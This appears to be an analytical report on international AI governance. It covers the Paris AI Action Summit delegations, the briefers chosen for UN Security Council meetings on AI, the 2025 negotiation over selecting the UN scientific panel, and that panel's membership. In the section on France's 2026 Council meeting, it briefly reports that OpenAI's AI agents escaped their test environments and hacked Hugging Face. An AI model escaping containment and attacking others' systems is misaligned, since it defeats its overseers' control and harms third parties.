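Several guests quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* said that the wider guest list had made a difference. Mozilla's Linda Griffin said that the French "did a good job of broadening the tent" and that she had never been at a large AI gathering where people spoke so sharply about market concentration in a few companies. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the summit would be remembered as the moment when governments began to treat AI as a public asset, and he largely credited India's presence as co-chair.

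They qualified their praise. Griffin heard franker conversations at the fringe events than on the main stage. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped that civil society's share of the places in Paris was "the floor and not the ceiling". Abeba Birhane, who runs a research group on AI accountability, doubted that "public interest" AI meant much more than giving the public more AI. Caroli had the impression that industry and investors were at one summit and everybody else was at a livelier one.

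At Bletchley, campaigners against AI's present harms and researchers worried about catastrophe had competed for a hundred places. Both groups came to Paris, but they mostly ended up on the fringe of the summit. Company executives and politicians who wanted AI to move faster gained the most prominence.

### The delegations

A host has little say over whom other governments send, and the two largest AI powers sent very different groups to Paris.

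On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance would travel without technical staff from the American AI Safety Institute. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the natural counterpart of the British one. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two close to the planning and one briefed on it. None of the institute, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security immediately commented.

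A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed on the record that two of its officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would attend. Li later recalled hearing Parker speak at the American embassy that week about the opportunities of AI. The claim that the institute's staff were absent rests only on the three unnamed sources. BusinessWorld reprinted the story, which adds no independent confirmation. Still, three sources are a reasonable basis for the claim, and there is no sign that anyone in the administration denied it.

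Reuters gave no reason for the decision, and the available facts fit a deliberate snub and ordinary disorder about equally well. In his speech, Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and added that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. His government may therefore have had little use for a team of safety testers. But the administration had cancelled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials generally, including the institute's staff. It had been in office for less than three weeks. It may have wanted a small delegation run from the White House, or it may not have decided yet what to do with an institute it had inherited from Joe Biden.

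Whatever the reason, the American government's own specialists in testing advanced models missed the largest AI summit so far, and France had made the same subject a minor part of its programme. The two governments otherwise agreed on little that week. The United States declined to sign the declaration, reportedly because of its language on inclusion and the environment, and Vance left before the president of the European Commission spoke.

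China did nearly the reverse. Macron had invited Xi Jinping, who sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. DGA Group reports that Zhang brought a sizeable delegation of officials connected with China's AI safety community, and that they presented a new national network for AI safety and development as China's counterpart to the Western institutes. The delegation was one of the larger groups of officials working on safety at the summit, where the host had pushed the subject to the margins. China may have been seeking international standing as much as safety, and it had a motive to look cooperative when Washington did not.

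## Security Council briefings: one forum, four presidencies, different experts

Li and LeCun briefed the UN Security Council at the invitation of the United States seven weeks before the Paris summit. Nine months after that briefing, South Korea invited Bengio to brief the Council. By September 2026, four governments had chosen briefers for a Council meeting on AI.

### What the president decides

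The monthly presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, and the president usually adds one or two "signature events" on subjects it chooses. The president also proposes the briefers for these events. Other members can force a vote on the briefers, but none did at the first two AI meetings. In the UN Security Council record for July 2023 and in the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), the foreign minister in the chair reads out the two briefers' names and continues with the meeting.

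Members quarrel more over the guests at informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which any member can organise without a vote on the speakers. At one in April 2023, Russia had its children's commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, speak while the International Criminal Court wanted her over the alleged abduction of Ukrainian children. Britain and the United States blocked the UN's live broadcast of the meeting, according to PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). An AI researcher is unlikely to provoke a similar dispute, so a president can choose AI speakers almost freely.

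Each president's concept note gives some idea of what that country wanted. But the officials who write the note probably also help pick the briefers, and may already know who they are when they write it. If the briefers match the note well, it could be because the officials wrote the note to suit them.

The Council held a fourth meeting on AI in September 2026, under France's presidency. It also discussed AI on 24 November 2026, but as part of a wider debate on drones and conflict resolution, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The table lists the outside briefers at the four meetings on AI.

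| President | Briefer | Nationality or birthplace | Main employer | Position on risk beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, July 2023 | Jack Clark | Born in Britain | Anthropic (US) | Co-founded a company that stresses safety |
| | Yi Zeng | China | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed the extinction statement |
| United States, December 2024 | Yann LeCun | France and United States | Meta and New York University (US) | Dismissed existential risk |
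| | Fei-Fei Li | United States | Stanford (US) | Seems to have put present harms first |
| South Korea, September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Université de Montréal and LawZero (Canada) | Signed the extinction statement |
| | Yejin Choi | Born in South Korea | Stanford (US) | Stressed that large models lack common sense |
| France, September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Canada | As above | Signed the extinction statement |
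| | Sam Altman | United States | OpenAI (US) | Signed the extinction statement |
| | Dario Amodei | United States | Anthropic (US) | Signed the extinction statement |
| | Clément Delangue | France | Hugging Face (US) | Championed open models |

### Britain's first two names

On 27 June 2023 James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, told PassBlue that his government would invite the Secretary-General "along with two AI experts". Five days later, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast by a non-profit that follows the Council's work, listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kai-Fu Lee of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures as the expected experts. By 14 July, when Britain sent out its concept note, the experts were Clark and Zeng.

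Nobody seems to have explained the change. Hassabis and Lee may have declined, or Britain may only have been considering them, since PassBlue wrote on 3 July that Britain had not yet announced any names. Still, it is rare to see whom a host considered before it chose its guests.

Lee was born in Taiwan, runs his firm from Beijing and is known for a book about the rivalry between Chinese and American AI. Zeng is an academic who had signed the extinction statement. They have little in common except that both work on AI in Beijing, which suggests that Britain mainly wanted an expert from China and that Zeng's worries about extinction were at most a secondary reason for choosing him.

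The other seat passed from Hassabis, the head of one leading AI developer, to Clark, a co-founder of another. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, as had Clark's colleague Amodei, and both Hassabis and Clark were born in Britain. Clark was a technology journalist, not a scientist, and worked on policy at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. Britain apparently cared more about having someone from a company that built the most advanced models than about whether that person did research.

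Britain's note only partly matches these choices. It cites warnings from "many leading experts" that more general AI, not yet developed, could endanger humanity, and it lists "frontier" risks such as cyberattacks and new weapons of mass destruction. But it gives more space to peacekeeping, aid deliveries, ceasefire monitoring and disinformation, and none of its three questions for members mentions extinction. It also suggests that the Council could offer a platform to civil society experts, although neither briefer came from civil society.

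Clark told the Council that governments could not leave AI's development solely to companies, and Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. Both messages suited the British government, which was about to host a safety summit that Cleverly announced again from the chair. Cleverly also called Britain home to many of the world's pioneering AI developers and leading safety researchers, but he had invited no one who worked for a British institution.

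### Two Americans for an American presidency

The United States was the only Council president to fill both seats with people from its own institutions. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, was open about the national interest, telling the Council that "as home to the world's leading tech companies", his country had a responsibility to influence how AI evolved.

This is the strongest evidence from the Council that a president favoured its own nationals. It would be stronger if a smaller country had held the presidency. A large share of the most eminent AI researchers work in the United States, so an American official who ignored nationality could easily have chosen two Americans. But Britain had made a point of inviting someone from China, and the United States did not seek a similar balance.

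Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the American concept note. One of the note's four questions was how to identify and reduce AI's risks while "avoiding a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Another was about the gap between rich and poor countries, and a third was about military uses. None mentioned loss of control.

LeCun's known views made him a natural guest for such a discussion. He told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and asked governments to unify their rules to avoid hindering open-source models. Li called for much more public investment in AI and for a research institute shared between countries.

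The choice of LeCun fits American policy as a whole less closely. Joe Biden's administration had obtained safety commitments from the leading companies and, a month before the meeting, had launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Blinken described both efforts to the Council. Someone from the American institute would have been better suited to support that work than LeCun, a famous sceptic of the AI safety field. But the dangers Blinken described were mostly hackers, repressive governments and malfunctioning weapons, and LeCun's views did not conflict with those concerns.

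Li may also have been an easy choice because the UN had already accepted her as an adviser on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Bengio was on the board too, so membership can't explain why the United States preferred her to him.

### South Korea and Bengio

South Korea's choice of Bengio is the best evidence against the idea that Council presidents pick experts who share their priorities. In its concept note, the government gave about equal weight to AI's benefits and risks. It asked members how AI could help with peacekeeping and early warning, how to apply international law, and which risks of misuse were most urgent. It did not mention extinction or loss of control, yet its first outside briefer was the scientist best known for warning about both.

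Bengio's position probably mattered more than his opinions. In the note, South Korea reminded members that it had hosted the Seoul summit, for which he had prepared the interim edition of his safety report. He was therefore familiar to officials there and to the other governments that had nominated advisers to the report. He spoke by video, so he did not need to travel.

The government had also changed since Seoul. In 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol's administration had chosen Andrew Ng, who doubted the more dramatic warnings, to give its forum's keynote. Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the Council debate, took office in June 2025. His government may have been more worried about advanced AI than Yoon's. Or the same foreign ministry officials might have proposed Bengio under either president, because a Council meeting on peace and security calls for a different speaker from a technology forum.

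Choi was the only briefer at this meeting with a link to the host. She was born in South Korea and studied at Seoul National University before making her career in the United States. She is known for research on common sense in AI. She told the Council that the field needed smaller systems that more countries could build. That argument would appeal to a country that has its own AI companies but cannot match American spending.

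In its note, South Korea listed her only by her posts at Stanford. It could have promoted a national champion by inviting someone from Samsung, Naver or KAIST, all of which had been at the Seoul summit. The debate was the main event of South Korea's presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the country gave neither seat to a Korean institution.

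### France changes its mind about Bengio

France opened its Paris summit in February 2025 with Li, and Bengio presented his report on a campus outside the city. On 23 September 2026, France put Bengio first among the Council's four briefers. A French official gave the speaking order the day before in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026): Bengio, then Altman, then Amodei and Delangue by video.

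*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. An anonymous European diplomat told Reuters (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*) that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, made much the same point from the chair. According to Xinhua, he argued that AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

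Three of the four briefers had signed the extinction statement, so views matched more closely here than at any earlier Council meeting. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio told members that AI companies themselves admitted to catastrophic risks, and he called for the licensing of frontier AI. An OpenAI executive said beforehand that Altman planned to ask for common benchmarks for AI's capabilities and safeguards. In Xinhua's summary, all four briefers thought AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory problems.

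Events explain Bengio's move from the margins to first place better than a change in his views, because he had been giving similar warnings since 2023. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Some of the industry's leading figures had begun to say that development might need to slow down for safety reasons, according to Euractiv's *Sam Altman von OpenAI wird nächste Woche vor dem UN-Sicherheitsrat berichten*. Bengio had also become co-chair of the UN scientific panel, which gave France a neutral reason to invite him.

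The July incident may explain two of the other choices, since Altman and Delangue led the two companies involved. Delangue also suited France as host because he is French and championed the open models that France had promoted in Paris. But France doesn't seem to have arranged the meeting to promote French AI, since it passed over LeCun and Mistral's Arthur Mensch, who are both French and had been prominent in Paris.

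France also invited three heads of American companies to discuss a danger that the American government did not want the UN to govern. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the objection in the Council. The United States could have asked for a vote on the briefers, but there is no sign that it did.

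### What the comparison can show

All four presidents invited at least one person born in the presiding country or holding its citizenship. For Britain, South Korea and France, this is unlikely to be pure chance, because relatively few of the world's best-known AI figures come from any one of them. But counting either birthplace or citizenship makes a match more likely. None of these three hosts chose anyone who worked mainly for one of its own institutions. They may have mildly preferred compatriots or simply found them easier to approach.

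Shared opinions explain the American and French choices fairly well, the British ones partly and the South Korean ones poorly. Fame explains part of all four lists, but LeCun and Bengio shared a Turing Award, so it cannot explain why the United States chose LeCun while South Korea and France chose Bengio. Each man was chosen by at least one Council president whose stated concerns resembled his own. With only three such choices, one of which fits badly, the pattern is at best suggestive evidence that shared opinions mattered.

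The dates also make the comparison difficult. Britain held its meeting eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and France held its own after AI agents had broken into another company's systems. A single government might have chosen different experts in those two years, as France's treatment of Bengio suggests. The number of outside briefers had also doubled by the French meeting, which made it easier to include both a scientist and several executives.

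Britain invited a signatory of the extinction statement, the United States invited the statement's best-known opponent, and the next two presidents both invited Bengio. This sequence does not show a steady move from safety to competitiveness. If the Council's choice of experts followed the politics of AI, it returned to safety in 2025, seven months after Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

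The range of places the experts came from barely changed. Nine people filled the ten seats, and all of them worked mainly for institutions or companies in the United States, Canada or China. Developing countries sat on the Council at each of these meetings, but none held the presidency, so none had the chance to propose the briefers.

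## The 2025 UN negotiation over who should choose the scientists

Developing countries had a stronger position in the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote. They negotiate as the Group of 77, which has 134 members, all with a vote except Palestine, an observer. Between January and August 2025, the Assembly's members argued over how to choose the 40 scientists on the UN scientific panel, and the rule changed in almost every draft.

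In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI and chose its 39 members himself. They spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI, according to the United Nations Information Center (2026). IISD records that they proposed a standing scientific panel. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, but put off deciding how to choose its members. Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, ran the 2025 negotiation and wrote the drafts.

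| Draft | Government nominations | Who had the last word | Limit by nationality or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February (elements paper) | Not mentioned | Unclear; a selection committee would oversee the process | None |
| 19 March (zero draft) | Allowed, alongside others | Secretary-General for 20 experts, General Assembly for 40 advisers | None, but equal seats for each region among the advisers |
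| 15 May (first revision) | For half the appointment committee | The appointment committee | None known |
| 4 June (second revision) | "Due consideration", alongside others | General Assembly, on a closed list from the Secretary-General | None |
| 24 June (third revision) | "Due consideration", alongside others | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's list | Two per nationality |
| 17 July (fourth revision) | Not mentioned | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's list | Two per affiliation |
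| 26 August (resolution 79/325) | "Due consideration", for governments only | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's list | Two per nationality or affiliation |

### March: two committees with unequal powers

The ambassadors' first paper, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed an open nomination process "overseen by a selection committee" but did not specify who would sit on it. Two weeks later, the Group of 77 (2025) told the ambassadors that it "strongly rejects" the idea. The Group wanted governments to nominate and elect the panel's bureau (its leadership) and saw no need for a committee in between.

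The zero draft of 19 March dropped the selection committee and split the panel into "an Expert Committee of twenty members appointed by the Secretary-General" and "an Advisory Committee of forty members elected by the General Assembly". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the draft with its own comments.

States would have elected forty advisers, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the twenty members of the Expert Committee, which would have had most of the power. The committee would oversee everything the panel published, define its research areas, set up its working groups and choose their chairs, while the advisers would "contribute". The Secretary-General would also pick the committee's two chairs. Governments, other interested parties and networks of AI experts could nominate people for the committee, but no government could block a candidate.

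The draft divided the elected advisers' seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, giving each group eight. Eastern Europe, with 23 countries, would have had as many seats as Africa, with 54. China, India, Japan and South Korea would all have competed for the eight Asia-Pacific seats. Regional groups at the UN often agree beforehand on only as many candidates as they have seats, which leaves the rest of the Assembly little to decide. If they had done so here, a scientist disliked by her own government or its neighbours would probably never have reached the ballot.

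Seven civil society organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and three researchers objected to this part of the draft as "government-centric" in their *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). They feared that the elected advisers might weaken what the experts wrote. The ICC liked the small Expert Committee, but it asked how the Assembly would elect the advisers and wanted individuals to be able to apply. Governments went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

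### May: an appointment committee

The first revision merged the two committees into a single panel of 40, whose members an Independent Appointment Committee would choose. States would nominate and elect ten members of the appointment committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks.

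The draft was an attempt to give both sides something. It created the plenary of governments that the Group of 77 had wanted, a "Plenary on AI" that would elect the states' half of the committee and discuss the panel's work twice a year. But it also brought back a committee between governments and scientists, which the Group had rejected in March.

No single government could have stopped an appointment under this plan. If the committee decided by majority, even the ten members elected by states would have needed a vote from someone the Secretary-General had chosen, and those ten were unlikely to agree on every name. A government that wanted a particular scientist appointed or rejected would have had to influence committee members whose job was to be independent of it.

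This draft probably gave governments the least direct role in choosing the scientists. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published by Global Partners Digital, a London group that works on human rights and technology, called the committee an important improvement. The committee proposal lasted less than three weeks.

### June: an open call and a closed list

In their letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said the second revision combined their own "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement with edits from governments. The text, which the United Nations published as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dropped the appointment committee and the plenary. The Secretary-General would "launch a criteria-based open call" and recommend "a closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. He would give due consideration to nominations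 by member states "and other nominations".

The word "closed" presumably meant that the Assembly could accept or reject the forty names together but could not replace individual names. A government that disliked one scientist would then have to oppose the other 39 as well, or persuade the Secretary-General to leave the name off before he sent the list. The Group of 77 would have more influence because it has more than two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly and could reject any list if it voted together. The Secretary-General would have to consider that when he chose the names.

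Global Partners Digital called the change a "clear regression" and warned against a "purely state-led selection process". "Purely state-led" is too strong, because anyone could apply and the Secretary-General, not a government, would make the list. Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 could not support the draft either. This suggests that the ambassadors had found a middle position, although the Group's objections seem to have been at least as much about help for developing countries as about appointments.

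The third revision, which the United Nations published on 24 June, dropped the word "closed". This may have made little practical difference, since the Secretary-General would still recommend exactly as many people as there were seats. More importantly, the draft added a limit of "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality". It also barred UN employees and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous version had only encouraged them to do.

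The nationality limit would have changed the panel's membership more than any other clause under negotiation. It meant the 40-member panel would include at least 20 nationalities and at most four American and Chinese citizens combined. No summit host had accepted a similar limit. At Bletchley, nearly half of the academic and civil society entries had been American. But the limit applied to citizenship rather than employer, so a panel could comply and still include many people who work at American universities. The draft did not explain how to count someone with two nationalities, such as LeCun.

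### July and August: two provisions disappear and return

The fourth revision, issued by the United Nations on 17 July, left out government nominations. It also replaced the limit by nationality with a limit of two people "of the same affiliation". That version would have allowed a list with ten Americans from five universities, provided the Secretary-General could still judge the list geographically balanced. The draft did ask him to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, including developing countries.

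It is unclear who asked for these changes. They suited countries with many eminent researchers, which had the most to lose from a limit of two and whose scientists would do well in an open competition without government help. The new wording about developing countries looks like an attempt to compensate the other countries.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called this the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go forward unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one probably did, since the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) came with a fifth revision dated 1 August.

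The objection may have been about something other than the scientists. The fourth revision also called for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance, a plan that had been contentious in an earlier version. In *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), CADE judged the softening of this plan to be the most significant change in the final text. Governments may have negotiated the declaration and the choice of scientists together, trading concessions on one for concessions on the other.

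The UN General Assembly adopted the final rule without a vote on 26 August 2025, in the third paragraph of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The rule keeps the open call and the Secretary-General's list of 40. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations and can choose at most two people who share a nationality or an affiliation.

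The final August text restored government nominations and the nationality limit, kept the affiliation limit and the wording on developing countries, and left out the June phrase "and other nominations". The June text had given nominations from universities and scientific societies the same standing as those from governments, but the August text mentioned only government nominations. On this point, it favoured governments more than any version since the open call first appeared.

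The Secretary-General must give a government's nominee "due consideration", but he doesn't have to choose her or explain why he didn't. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) also required every candidate to fill in a form and send a short CV, in English, so a nomination could not replace an application. Scientists could apply without a nomination or their government's approval, and their government could not formally stop them. By contrast, each government names its own adviser to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report.

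### What the two sides wanted

Tony Oweke represented the 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and wrote *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) for it. By his account, the developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

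Oweke has inside knowledge of the talks, but he was speaking for one side, and his word "tenuous" understates what that side first asked for. In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states, and it was still asking for both in March. However, it wanted the scientists in the working groups to be independent and selected transparently on merit, so governments would control the panel's leadership but leave the research to others.

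The developing countries' best argument is that governments have to use the panel's findings. Oweke thinks governments will do so only if they see the panel as responsive to their priorities and representative of countries like their own. A choice based on reputation alone would probably favour people at institutions in a few countries, much as the choice of Security Council briefers does. A nomination gives a good scientist in a less prominent country a better chance of being noticed. The Group also had reason to distrust a process run entirely by UN officials. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and money and lobbying governments to strengthen their positions, which is why governments of all kinds wanted the UN to supply only administrative help.

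The opposing argument is that a scientific panel is useful only if it can report things governments would rather not hear. An expert who owes her seat to a government may hesitate to criticise how it uses AI for surveillance, and readers may doubt her even if she doesn't hesitate. The civil society letter adds that the work is unpaid, and that good researchers have little reason to do it for a panel that is not truly independent. A government with a poor record on academic freedom could also use its nominations to reward loyal scientists.

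Each side's principle matched its interests. Open competition puts rich countries at little disadvantage, because their researchers already have the publications and contacts that selectors look for. Nominations offer more to countries without those advantages. Many of the same rich governments had been willing to choose experts elsewhere. Canada, France, Britain and the United States had all sent serving officials to the Expert Advisory Panel. The two positions are compatible, because that panel only comments on drafts, whereas the UN scientists write the report. But these governments evidently did not object to every case of governments choosing experts.

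In its *EU Statement* to the panel's co-chairs, delivered after the panel started work, the European Union stressed that members serve "independently of any government, company, or institution" and asked how the panel dealt with conflicts of interest. This is consistent with Oweke's description of the richer countries.

The Group of 77 (2025) accepted the August text but insisted that its flexibility did not mean giving up its core priorities. Its first priority was help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity. "Meaningful participation in nomination processes" came after that, so the Group may have cared less about nominations than the repeated redrafting suggests. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) said it had always wanted a selection that was "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based". A year earlier, it had used those words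 about selection for the working groups but had asked for the bureau to be elected.

### The Oxford proposal

Both sides worried about corporate influence, and Oweke reports wide agreement that the panel should be independent of the largest technology firms. In April 2025, a group linked to Oxford University proposed excluding people who worked for those firms, but none of the published drafts did.

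In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people "with no direct ties to either industry or government". Their rule would exclude anyone currently employed by a government or a company, or receiving significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could still apply. Robert Trager had spoken in Seoul in 2024.

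Under the proposal, the Secretary-General's technology office would screen the applicants and propose a list, which a council of 40 member states would have to approve. The General Assembly would elect the council, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open. The leading AI countries would be expected to be among its members. The council would generally make decisions by a two-thirds majority. If that rule applied to the list, 14 of the 40 states could block it.

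Morse and colleagues reasoned that governments would take the panel more seriously if they had approved its members, and that the ban on outside ties would protect members from pressure. They knew the ban would also deprive the panel of some knowledge, since companies have information about the latest systems that nobody else has. So they suggested one advisory council for industry and another for civil society, and allowed up to three people with outside ties in each working group.

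The ICC had argued against such a ban a few weeks earlier. It said that many advances in AI come from private companies, so a panel without their scientists would be out of touch with real developments. The ICC had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair. The ban would have excluded LeCun, who was then at Meta, and most of the advisers whom governments had named to the Expert Advisory Panel. The proposal is less clear about researchers at state institutions such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng works. If they count as government employees, the ban would affect some countries much more than others.

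The final rule resembles the proposal in that the Secretary-General draws up a list and states approve it. The negotiators may have taken the idea from Oxford, but the UN already appoints its High Commissioner for Human Rights in much the same way. On outside ties, governments chose disclosure and the limit of two members per affiliation. That limit stops any one company from dominating the panel, but it does not stop the industry as a whole from doing so. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

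### How the climate panel does it

The Group of 77 took its model from the IPCC. Governments elect the bureaux of the IPCC's three working groups. Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors for its reports, and the bureaux choose mainly from these nominees. For the current round of reports, the IPCC (2025) received more than 3,771 nominations and selected 664 people, or about one in six. Its criteria were much the same as the UN's for AI, including expertise, regional spread and gender balance, but it also wanted a mix of newcomers and people who had worked on earlier reports.

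Nomination therefore matters more in the IPCC than at the AI panel. A climate scientist whom no government or observer organisation nominates can become an author only if a bureau knows her published work and picks her, while an AI scientist without a nomination can apply herself. But governments cannot directly appoint their nominees as IPCC authors. The developing countries were asking for influence over both the nominations and the election of the people who choose among the nominees. In August they got only limited influence over nominations.

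Governments may have argued so much over the rule partly because the AI panel had far fewer places than the IPCC. The IPCC's 664 places are enough to include scientists from most interested countries. The AI panel had 40 seats for 193 countries, so most governments would have no national on it under any rule.

The IPCC's procedures would also have been hard to follow on the Assembly's schedule. The IPCC's reporting cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, partly because governments review drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel has to report every year. Morse and colleagues would have kept government approval of the report but replaced the IPCC's consensus rule with a two-thirds vote, so that one or two states could not hold it up. The Assembly gave governments no power to approve the AI panel's reports, so they could influence the science mainly through the choice of members.

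Oweke mainly criticizes governments for leaving too much open. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest, but Resolution 79/325 does not establish how the AI panel should set its rules. He calls the text "vague" and attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on anything more detailed.

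## The forty members of the UN scientific panel: applications, appointment and objections

The UN first applied the August rule that autumn. It had more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats and needed a list that most governments would accept. The process took about fifteen weeks, from the close of the open call to the vote in the General Assembly.

### From 2,600 applications to one list

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called the review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It may have been independent of governments, but the same three organisations also supply the panel's secretariat, which Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, coordinates. According to Oweke, writing for the Council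 on Foreign Relations, governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the technology office, which now helps Gill run it.

Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026. Gill told journalists that the people on it had globally recognised expertise in AI, and that geography and gender had also counted (Global Issues, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, 2026). These were also the criteria in the open call, and they don't explain why one well-qualified computer scientist was chosen over dozens of others.

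The table shows what the UN made public at each step and what it seems to have kept private.

| Step | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Open call, 25 September to 31 October 2025 | Criteria, questions on the form, number of applications and countries | Names of applicants |
| Nominations by governments | That the UN would consider them | Which governments nominated whom |
| Review by three UN bodies | Names of the bodies | Individual reviewers, scores, any shortlist |
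| Secretary-General's list, 4 February 2026 | The 40 names and general reasons | Reasons for each choice |
| General Assembly vote, 12 February | Debate and result | |
| Election of co-chairs, 3 March | Result | Other candidates, number of votes |

The process was therefore fairly open at the beginning and end, but not when officials reduced 2,600 names to 40, so it is nearly impossible to tell whom the UN passed over. Of the five scientists who appear most often at the other meetings, only Bengio is on the panel. LeCun, Li, Russell and Yi Zeng may have applied and been rejected, or they may not have wanted three years of unpaid work.

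The call was also much broader than the guest list for a summit on advanced AI. The United Nations asked for specialists in fields including robotics, drug discovery, online harms, disinformation, ethics, standards and international law. Safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, was one of many fields listed. Most of the successful candidates still came from computing. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, and counted two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine.

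### Where the members come from and where they work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists one nationality for each person. On that basis, the 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the rule allows, and the other 34 countries have one each.

At least 11 of the 40 members work outside the country under which the UN lists them. Hoda Heidari, the only Iranian on the list, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia both teach at Princeton, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis.

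| Region | By listed nationality | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia and the Middle East, including Türkiye | 12 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 5 |

One of the five unclear cases is Maria Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. The profiles of the other four do not give a place of work: Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico), Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde), Bilal Mateen (Pakistan) and Maximilian Nickel (Germany). Kherroubi Garcia looked up where members were based and found nine in the United States and four in Britain. If he placed the other members in the same way, four of the five unclear cases are based in those two countries.

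Africa loses the most members when the panel is counted by place of work instead of nationality. Of the eight African members, only Vukosi Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda clearly work in their own countries. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a laboratory for Microsoft in Kenya. Others work in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States.

The Group of 77 had wanted more influence over the choice of members. Counting China, 19 of the 40 members are citizens of its countries, but only ten clearly work in one. Kherroubi Garcia thinks this matters because technology tends to carry the assumptions of the places where it is built. He also argues that people who move abroad are still Senegalese or Iranian, and that the panel benefits from their having lived in more than one place.

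Both points seem right. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may understand her country's problems very well, but she doesn't have to do her research with the computing power available in Dakar. Some members also have professional ties both abroad and in their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

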